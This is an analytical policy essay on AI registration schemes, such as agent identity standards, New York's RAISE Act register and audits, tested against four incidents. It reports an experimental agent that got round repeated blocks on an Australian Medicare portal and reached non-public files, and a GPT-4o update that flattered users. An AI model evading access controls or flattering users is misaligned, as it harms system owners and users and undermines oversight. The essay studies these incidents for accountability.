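Several organisations are working on the technical parts of such a scheme. In July 2026 China issued seven guidance standards for connecting AI agents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series. Their subjects include identity codes for agents, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, and tool use, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's industry newsletter, *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The standards are meant to let agents from different companies recognise one another and work together.

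Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, surveys similar work elsewhere. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative whose main research priorities include identity and authentication. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium is developing open standards for agent identity and for how agents find each other. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording an agent's actions and tool calls. Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January.

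Srinivasan is concerned about tasks that pass through several companies' agents. During a task, one company's agent may choose a second company's agent, which may call a third. No person selects the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle how three companies should share the blame. Srinivasan would require a record at every handover of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. The technology to keep these records largely exists, but no law yet requires companies to use it.

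### What an auditor can check

Deployment entries describe real use, much of which an auditor can check against records the AI company does not control. For example, the bank's entry might describe an agent that handles about 20,000 sessions a day, answers account questions, and can move up to $500 between a customer's own accounts.

The spending limit is the easiest to check. The bank's payment system keeps its own list of what the agent's credentials allow, and if the limit there is $5,000, the entry is wrong. An auditor can check this without knowing anything about machine learning. The auditor can also check the bank's figure for volume against Larkfield's invoices, since Larkfield charges for every request.

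To check the stated use, the auditor has to look at what the agent does. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would probably reveal whether an agent that the bank had registered for account questions was regularly giving customers investment advice, but it could easily miss something that happens once in 10,000 sessions. Reading private conversations is intrusive, so the auditor might start with the list of tools the agent used and read the conversations only where something looked odd.

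Logs also need to be checked, because the company that keeps them could delete an embarrassing session. Session IDs can help reveal this. If the payment system recorded a transfer under an ID that is missing from the bank's agent logs, either the logs are incomplete or somebody has misused the ID. None of the checks, including this one, shows whether the agent's weights or filters match their own registry entries.

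### Numbers, privacy and self-hosted models

A full register of deployments would be large. If each of Larkfield's 5,000 business customers offered the public one product built on Wren, China's approach would require up to 5,000 registrations for those products alone, more than five times the number China has now. Officials could manage that many short entries, particularly if they asked for detail only about deployments with many users or wide permissions.

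Registering every instance would produce more records than anyone could review. Larkfield has 40 million sessions a day, or 14.6 billion a year, and nearly all the records would concern homework, recipes and other harmless things. Storage would not be a problem, since records of one kilobyte each would take up only 40 gigabytes a day. It would be better for deployers to keep the session records for a fixed period and for the registry to list only the deployers, their signing keys and where an investigator should send a request.

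This arrangement also protects privacy better than a central database. Chan and colleagues warn that session times and activities can reveal who a user is even when the ID contains no name. Websites could recognise a long-running assistant by its ID and track it as they now track people with cookies. A government could demand the list that links IDs to accounts. In the A-corp proposal, Arbel and colleagues want owners on the public record but also say that an agent's credential need not reveal its owner in everyday dealings. These aims conflict if anyone can look up the company's number, because a shopkeeper can then find out whose agent has just bought something.

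Self-hosted models are the hardest to cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can run and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight. That leaves no deployer to file an entry, issue an ID or keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service that would give such users an ID, like the one that already issues security certificates to websites. Honest users might welcome this if banks and online shops began to require IDs. But users would supply the attributes attached to the ID themselves, so they could describe a heavily modified model as the original.

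Such requirements also reach only agents that need something from somebody else. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Someone running one of these generators on a home computer doesn't deal with any bank, telephone company or website that could ask for a registration number.

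## Registering developers

A register of companies would be far shorter than a register of deployments. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms developing frontier AI at five to ten in 2025, so an official would soon notice if one had not filed. New York's register, which opened on 10 November 2026 for filings due by 1 January 2027, covers companies.

### New York's disclosure statement

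Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), creates the duty to register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. Larkfield would have to file before it trained Wren in New York or used it there purely for its own work. If it did both in Texas but sold access to New Yorkers, it would still have to file because it would be deploying Wren in New York.

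The statement begins with Larkfield's identity and every name under which it does business, followed by the addresses of its principal place of business and each office in the state. This information helps an official or a court find the company, though Larkfield's ordinary corporate filings probably contain most of it already.

In the ownership fields, a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, meaning the real owners, even if they hold their stake through other companies. It must also list anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. If Larkfield sold shares to the public, it would have to list only owners of 50% or more, and it might well have none. Officials would then have to look up its large shareholders in its securities filings. A private laboratory that belongs to a listed company seems to fall under both rules, and the section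 does not make clear which one prevails.

The statement ends by listing a main, a second and a third contact. The main contact must handle inquiries from the registry office and other government bodies. These contacts may be the most useful part of the statement, because they give an official who hears of a dangerous fault late on a Friday someone to call.

Larkfield has to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. Releasing a model changes none of the listed fields, so Larkfield could file in January 2027, replace Wren with a much more capable model that summer, and leave its entry unchanged until January 2029.

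The duty to refile when a frontier model changes owners may not apply to the new owner. Suppose Larkfield sells Wren to a telephone company that has never trained a model. Larkfield's new statement could be identical to the old one, and the telephone company may not have to file at all. The New York State Senate's text of the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, so buying one does not make a company a frontier developer. The register would then list the company that sold the model and omit the company running it. A penalty clause does mention "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, which might cover the buyer, but the act never defines "large frontier model".

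The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. It could apparently publish their owners too, since only the contacts are expressly excluded, but it does not have to. Registered companies share the cost of running the scheme.

### Room for more fields

New York could make this register much more informative without a new statute. The office decides the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A separate section lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as the submission of companies' safety frameworks. On a natural reading, the office could ask each developer to list its models, their versions and the dates it put them into service.

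News reports on the portal mention no such fields. Chip Dispatch describes the duties that come with registration, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) covers the deadline and the agencies involved, but neither describes the form in detail. For now, the statutory list is the best guide to what an entry contains.

The office may also lack the staff to use more information. It is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. A new research centre at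 Binghamton University, funded by $55 million in donations and capital funding, should provide some technical help. Chip Dispatch reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

A list of models would take little expertise to administer, though. Larkfield could list its models on one page, and DIGIT could check the list against the reports Larkfield has to publish about new and substantially modified models. A company is unlikely to find that burdensome.

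### Which laws create a register

New York copied its trigger from California, but only New York added a register. Illinois has also passed a law, and a federal bill is in the House.

| Law | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | No, only duties |
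| New York's RAISE Act | The same; registration applies only above the revenue line | Portal open, law effective 1 January 2027 | Yes, of companies |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a scheme similar to California's | Enacted, effective at the start of 2027 | None in Chip Dispatch's summary, which lists duties and independent audits |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training compute, plus company revenue and AI spending | A bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 | Yes, of companies, if enacted |

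The duties differ less than the table might suggest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes California's and New York's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A Californian official can read Larkfield's published documents, but has no official list for identifying companies that should have published documents and did not.

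The federal bill has made little visible progress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only its introduction and referral to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the FRONTIER Act came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act's requirements would vary with the size of the developer.

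Supporters of federal preemption want one national standard to replace differing state rules. A draft from two of its sponsors in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such a clause, if enacted, could suspend New York's register soon after the first companies joined it.

New York's law originally used a spending test instead of a revenue test. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models, Mondaq reported. Hochul complained at the time that the bill lacked specificity, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements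 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The change matters for new companies. Suppose some of Larkfield's researchers leave to found Saltmarsh, raise $3 billion from investors, and spend $300 million on computing power to train a model with 2×10^26 operations, but have nothing to sell yet. Saltmarsh would have been a large developer in its first year under the old test, but now it does not have to register until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, however capable its model is. It must still report critical safety incidents, because that duty covers every frontier developer, so DIGIT could receive an incident report from a company that is not on its register.

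The act also exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, along with the state's Empire AI research consortium. It does not cover government laboratories, because its definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI law should cover companies because much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such failures. A register of models would still be accurate in each case, because no model has changed.

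Risk can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that does. An evaluator who tested each separately might reasonably pass both. Trajectory Labs' cyberattack tests on Fable 5.1 exploited the same kind of gap.

One argument for registering developers rests on a comparison with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. American regulators accordingly oversee many financial firms as firms but approve drugs one at a time. A frontier model in service is more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps changing the filters, the monitoring and often the model itself.

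Their second argument is that compute thresholds become outdated. When legislators first proposed them, about 99% of a model's training compute went into pre-training. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20%, and developers were also getting large gains from having models do more computation before answering, which adds nothing to the training total. It also isn't always clear what to count. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing power used to run it might count as training. If a frontier model is used to find a far more efficient design, a developer could use that design to train an equally powerful model below the threshold.

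A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many developers. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including many well behind the frontier, and a small agency has to spread its attention over all of them. Replacing the threshold with a test for dangerous capabilities would create a worse problem, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those capabilities.

Spending should be a steadier trigger. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators who know little about machine learning can still understand a budget. A high enough spending threshold also exempts start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their illustrative figure of $1 billion a year would need revising as the industry grows, but it would probably need revising less often than a compute threshold. A cloud company that trains models on its own chips pays no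 outside supplier for that computing power, so the law would also need accounting rules for pricing it.

These are good arguments about the trigger, but weaker ones about the unit. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves discuss a mixed design, in which training a large model triggers duties that cover the whole company. They call it a possible step towards a trigger based fully on companies. New York's law is close to the mixed design.

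Another advantage, they argue, is that officials would not have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A developer could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report major decisions in between. This is a simpler approach to disclosure than the European and Californian rules on modified versions, but it is less helpful to an investigator. For example, a quarterly report that Larkfield's models had become better at using a command line would not identify which version was running on 9 August.

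### Small developers, spin-offs and copies

Ball and Ramakrishnan are most concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier. Their own evidence shows how quickly this can happen, as OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. If a small company can soon build what only Larkfield can build today, a register of the largest companies will not include that company.

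Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That seems right, but it only supports registering big companies and doesn't offer a way to find the small ones. They suggest that if only a few firms behind the frontier had a particular dangerous capability, a second set of company rules could cover them. If many people had it, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but admit that they don't have a very good answer to the wider problem.

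Evasion through corporate structure is easier to deal with. Larkfield could move its training into a subsidiary with no revenue, or divide one training run among three subsidiaries so that each performed about 6.7×10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to look past such arrangements, including tests for common control in banking and for integrated enterprises in labour law. Attempts at evasion would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

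New York's act deals with both manoeuvres. It adds the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so the subsidiary would count as a large developer. Its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which would probably make the three subsidiaries one developer. Neither provision covers Saltmarsh, which is independent of Larkfield. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would, because it also applies to a company that plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. The gap comes from New York's use of revenue as the trigger, and a company register could close it by using a different one.

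Open weights are harder for a register of developers to cover. If Larkfield published Wren's weights, its entry would stay the same while thousands of people ran and modified copies. New York's register would not list these people, because they have not themselves trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations. Even the clause on distilled models in the first version of the act would not have covered an ordinary fine-tuned copy. An official could still use the register to find out whom to ask about the original weights, but only if the official already knew that they came from Larkfield.

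Some harms come from one model rather than from its developer as a whole. If the July version of Wren has a fault that the March version lacks, an entry for Larkfield cannot distinguish the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules for companies can include duties about models. For example, a developer might have to keep an up-to-date model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, covering every model it offers to the public. The developer would decide what counts as a separate model. Every public model would then have a spec, but Larkfield could write a single spec for all three versions of Wren, as some laboratories already do for all their public models. The fault in the July version would then be a departure from a spec that applies equally to the March and November versions.

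### What a company audit can examine

Registration under New York's act does not lead to an audit. Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from 2027, so it will be the first of the three states to test such audits. A proposed successor to New York's act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also provides for audits and licensed independent verifiers.

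Such an auditor could probably examine the topics that New York requires a safety framework to cover, which include security for unreleased weights, internal governance, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. Larkfield must publish and follow its framework, so an auditor can compare the company's promises with its records.

To check security, the auditor could compare the accounts that can copy Wren's weights with the list of current employees. An account belonging to someone who left in April would be a clear failure. Outside specialists could also try to steal a harmless test file stored under the same protections. These checks cover every model in the same storage system, which is an advantage over auditing models one by one.

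An auditor can check how a developer governs its models by comparing dated records. New York requires the framework to explain how Larkfield reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Suppose the minutes show that the responsible committee approved the November version on 20 September, but computing records show that agents based on it started work on 3 September. The auditor would have found a breach without testing the model. The auditor could also use these records to check whether Larkfield's quarterly summaries to the state omit an internal project.

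An auditor can sometimes check adherence to the framework with simple arithmetic. If Larkfield promises in its framework to publish a report whenever further training exceeds 10% of the original compute, the auditor can check the year's training jobs against that threshold. The July version added only 5%, so Larkfield had to publish a report only for the November version, which added 40%.

Other promises require sampling. Suppose the framework commits Larkfield to a safety review of each of the 48 product changes it makes in a year, and staff skipped four. An auditor who picked 12 changes at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking all 48 would be better, and is feasible if Larkfield keeps its reviews in one place.

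Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from their published frameworks. They must keep the redacted information for five years, so it would exist for an auditor to review. But New York's act does not expressly give DIGIT a right to enter a company and inspect its records, and a power to require more reporting does not clearly include one.

A compliance audit is also only as demanding as the framework it checks against. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims, and they treat how detailed a framework should be as an open question. If Larkfield promises to consider risks "where appropriate", almost any record will satisfy the auditor, while a competitor with stricter rules and one minor breach would get a worse audit result.

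The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risk. In New York this means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A coding agent that deletes one customer's database falls far below this threshold, so Larkfield could follow its framework fully without having promised anything about that kind of failure.

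Legislators can require a narrower audit. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks, and submit to an independent compliance audit. An auditor under that law can start from the risk assessment of a particular model.

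A company-wide audit gives much weaker evidence about a model in service. If the auditor finds that Larkfield reviews changes carefully and restricts access to its weights, that suggests a bad release is less likely. The auditor still would not know whether the coding agent was using the July or the March version on 9 August, in which number format, or with which prompt. Larkfield may have this information in its records, but the auditor would have to ask for that session's records specifically, and New York's listed fields do not require Larkfield to keep them.

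## Tracing incidents through each kind of record

Four incidents between April 2025 and June 2026 had causes at different levels: a model's weights, its instructions, the servers that ran it, and a developer's internal use of an unreleased model. From the companies' own published accounts, we can work out how far an investigator would have got with only one kind of registry entry.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

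OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Staff monitored feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong.

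Further training caused the flattery. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some replies more likely than others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The new version did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

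Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Within six days, ChatGPT had therefore run at least three combinations of model version and system prompt under one name: the old version, the new version with its original prompt, and the new version with a patched prompt. For conversations during the rollback, the time alone is not enough to identify which version replied.

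OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. A registry that required entries only for new product names would not have recorded it. With a short entry for each change to the deployed weights, an investigator could have identified 24 April as the relevant date at once. Hashes alone would have confirmed only that the files had changed. If the entry had also stated the purpose of the added training, the investigator would have had reason to look at the user ratings.

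### Grok, July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds into the bot, and the update brought in a set of deprecated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. During that time the bot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Because Grok posts in public, readers of X saw the fault as it happened.

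Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would suggest a problem with how xAI had trained the model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI later blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying language model, for making the bot copy the tone of the posts around it. An investigator who started from Musk's explanation might have spent days testing unchanged weights.

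xAI had already had one such problem that year. It attributed an episode on 14 May, when Grok brought up a South African political topic in unrelated conversations, to an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, and it began publishing its prompts afterwards. So the public could already read a version of Grok's instructions in July. But instructions that reach a model through other code need not appear in a published prompt. A system entry that the company fills in by hand has the same weakness, whereas an automatic log of everything the model receives would have included the old text.

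The July episode also caused a later fault that would not have appeared as a change in any register. According to xAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), its new model Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Grok 4 could give that answer without any change to its weights, prompt or tools, because the web had changed. An investigator could have learned from a system entry that the model was able to search, but would have needed a log of the session to see what it found.

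### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three overlapping faults in the servers that ran its Claude models. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

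The other two faults began on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. A misconfiguration occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Separately, a change to how the software chose each token exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

Anthropic began deploying fixes on 2 September, four weeks after the first fault appeared. Users had complained in early August, but the company could not at first tell these complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

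A hash check would probably have found nothing wrong, since Anthropic described all three as infrastructure bugs. That result would still have been useful to an outside investigator, because many users suspected Anthropic of secretly substituting a weaker model. A system entry like the one Larkfield filed for its coding agent would have included the intended routing rule, which was correct throughout. To find the other two faults, an official would have needed a record of the serving software, down to the compiler and chip type.

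A record of deployments would have helped officials judge how badly each customer was affected. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and on Amazon's service the routing error never affected more than about 0.2% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a hospital's entry had shown that it used Claude through Amazon, an official could have told the hospital that it had probably avoided most of the problems.

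### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the government's account. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines, met repeated blocks, and found a way around them. It reached public and non-public files. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

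The model was experimental and never meant for release. According to the company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI was running it as part of internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products.

OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed records of its earlier training and evaluation activity, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the review covered "billions" of runs and that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened by Australian dates. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours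 after that. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), covered activity at four Australian bodies, some of it limited to apparently public material. Within a week, OpenAI disclosed another affected agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

A register of released versions would have had no entry for this model, and even a register that covered internal models might not have listed the version involved. Training adjusts a model's weights in thousands of small steps, so if the breach happened partway through a training run, those weights may have existed only briefly. OpenAI could identify them only if it had saved a copy from that point or could reconstruct one.

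A register of developers would have given Australian officials a contact at OpenAI, but for twelve weeks they did not know they had any reason to call. OpenAI lacked a direct contact in the government and wrote to a general mailbox. A register that gave each company an emergency number for reporting incidents might have saved several days.

An entry for internal deployment would have been more informative if the right event had triggered it. A rule that required filing when a new model first gets access to source code, training computers or weights could have missed this model, because the relevant access was to the live internet. Internet access combined with reduced safeguards should therefore also trigger an entry. The entry would have alerted officials to the risk in advance, but not to the breach itself.

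### What each record would have established

The table assumes that each register existed and was accurate. The version register has a short entry for every change to publicly deployed weights, and the system register includes prompts and routing. An asterisk marks a judgment that was inferred rather than reported by the company or government.

| Record | GPT-4o | Grok on X, July | Claude | Medicare portal |
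|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, but only once it had come forward |
| Model version | New version in service from 24 April | No new version to blame* | No new version to blame* | No entry, as OpenAI never released the model* |
| Weight artifact | Hashes changed, for an unknown reason* | Hashes matched* | Hashes matched* | No entry* |
| System | The new version, then the prompt patch on Sunday | The old instructions, if the log was automatic* | The intended routing, but not the faults* | Reduced safeguards, if the register covered internal systems* |
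| Deployment | ChatGPT was running the update | The bot on X was affected | Which customers used which cloud service* | Internal use with internet access, if the register covered it* |

No register identifies the fault in all four cases. The version register works best for GPT-4o, and the system register for Grok. For Claude, the weight register is useful mainly because it would let an investigator rule out the weights. The developer register gives the right company every time, but in the first three cases the company's name was already on the product.

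Four incidents are a small sample, and three of them come from well-known products whose faults users noticed. In all four, the company that trained the model also operated it, except for the share of Claude's traffic that went through Amazon and Google. The sample therefore does not show what happens when a developer and an independent deployer blame each other.

### The company, the component and the other deployments

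Attributing an incident can mean identifying the company responsible, the component that failed, or the other deployments that might fail in the same way. An investigator may identify one of these and still know very little about the others.

A court or a regulator usually starts by identifying the responsible company, because somebody has to answer questions and may have to pay. Identifying it was difficult only in the Medicare case, where the victim did not know an AI agent had been in its system. The agency's logs could show unusual requests, but requests do not normally include the name of the developer of the software that sends them. An instance ID on each request would have helped if OpenAI had attached one and the portal had kept it.

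Engineers need to find the faulty component before they can be confident of a repair, but a repair can work without showing which component was faulty. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the prompt on Sunday night, although the prompt had not caused it. If a registry had recorded only that edit, a later reader could easily have blamed the original prompt.

To find the other deployments at risk, an official has to search in the opposite direction, from a component to everything that contains it. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it was also selling date-stamped versions of GPT-4o to other companies through its API. An official who knew only that "GPT-4o" had a fault could not have told whether those companies' products shared it. With a register that linked each product to an exact version, the official could have found out in one search.

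The size of that search depends on which component failed. If a fault in the July weights caused the coding agent to delete a customer's database on 9 August, all four of Larkfield's products might be at risk, along with its 5,000 business customers and the insurer that trained its own derivative from the July version. If the cause was the prompt that Larkfield rewrote on 6 August, only the coding agent is affected. If a filter failed and the chat assistant uses the same one, Larkfield has two products to fix. Warning everyone before the failed component is known could worry thousands of firms unnecessarily, but the agent may delete another database if officials wait until they are certain.

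### Why investigators still need logs

A registry can show that something changed shortly before an incident, but that does not prove the change caused the incident. Larkfield's agent deleted the database three days after the new prompt went live. The agent was also running on fairly new weights, and the customer may have asked it to do something unusual.

The most direct way to find out is to repeat the session. The investigator runs the agent 200 times with the new prompt and 200 times with the old one, giving it the same requests and a copy of the same files each time. Suppose the agent deletes the database 12 times with the new prompt and never with the old one. If the prompt made no difference, the chance that all 12 deletions would happen with the new prompt is less than 1 in 4,000. The investigator could then reasonably conclude that the prompt contributed, even though the agent usually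 behaved well with it.

The registry provides the two prompts, the model version and the settings for this experiment. A log has to provide what the customer typed, which files the agent read, what its tools returned and which commands it ran. Without the log, the investigator would have to guess what the customer asked for, and might test a conversation in which neither prompt causes trouble.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough for incidents to be discovered. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had deleted records of its training and evaluation runs after 30 days, the review that began after the Hugging Face incident would probably never have found the breach. A rule that started the retention period when an incident was discovered would not help, because the records could be gone by then.

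One party's logs may not be enough to trace an incident. In an email of 10 September quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). But the later statement quoted by Gibson lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Further review may explain the difference. Either way, the government had good reason to start its own forensic investigation, because the portal's records are independent of OpenAI's.

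Even a developer that has all the records may not reach a firm answer. OpenAI knew every change in the April update and could test the two versions side by side, but its published assessment was only that each change "may have played a part". Anthropic had the conversations it needed but had deliberately made them hard for its engineers to read. A rule on logs therefore has to specify who can open them after an incident and with whose permission, as well as how long to keep them.

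### What incident reports ask for

Incident reports could connect an event to a registry entry, but American laws require very little information in them. Under section 1422 of New York's General Business Law, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The report does not have to include the model's name, version or registry number. California's law lists the same four items for reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which members of the public can also submit.

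A report on the GPT-4o update in this format could give the date as 24 April and describe an update that made the model flatter users. The report would be complete even if it didn't identify the version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. A careful company might include the version in the short statement, but an official could not count on that and could not easily search hundreds of free-text descriptions for one version.

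The question about internal use is a good one, and it would have separated the Medicare breach from the other three incidents. But a "yes" could mean either that an employee was using a finished model or that the model was still in training. Accounts of the breach differ on this point. The Prime Minister of Australia spoke of OpenAI's research team using a model to do internet research, while OpenAI described a task it had assigned to the model during training and evaluation.

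None of the four incidents clearly meets the definition of a critical safety incident in California's law, and New York's definition is very similar. California's covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported an injury from the Medicare breach, and a model that gets around a website's blocks has not necessarily deceived its developer. The most serious of the four could therefore have gone unreported under both laws.

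Reporting deadlines would have shortened the delay after OpenAI noticed the breach, but not the 54 days before it noticed. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, counted from when the developer learns of the incident. If the breach had qualified and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, its reports would have been due by 15 August in New York and 27 August in California, both before it wrote to Australia on 10 September.

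The EU asks for more through its AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice lists what a report should contain: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis. That analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, have a separate duty to report to national authorities.

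A report like that could help an investigator a lot, but "the model involved" may be less exact than it sounds, because the Commission counts a whole model line as one model. A company could correctly name GPT-4o or Wren and still leave an official unsure which version was running. The root-cause analysis would often identify the version, though the company might need weeks to finish it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The framework has 29 criteria, including seven mandatory ones and a group about the AI model. It is meant to let governments compare incidents from different countries and databases, for example to see whether a type of harm is becoming more common. A report can satisfy the framework and still omit most of the technical detail an investigator would need, and the framework does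 not itself oblige any company to report.

Australia may add another scheme. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) overstates the result in its headline, since the recommendation it quotes is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no reporting rule or start date. The proposed scope is still promising because it includes misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, so a reporting duty with that scope could cover an incident like the Medicare breach even if nobody was hurt.

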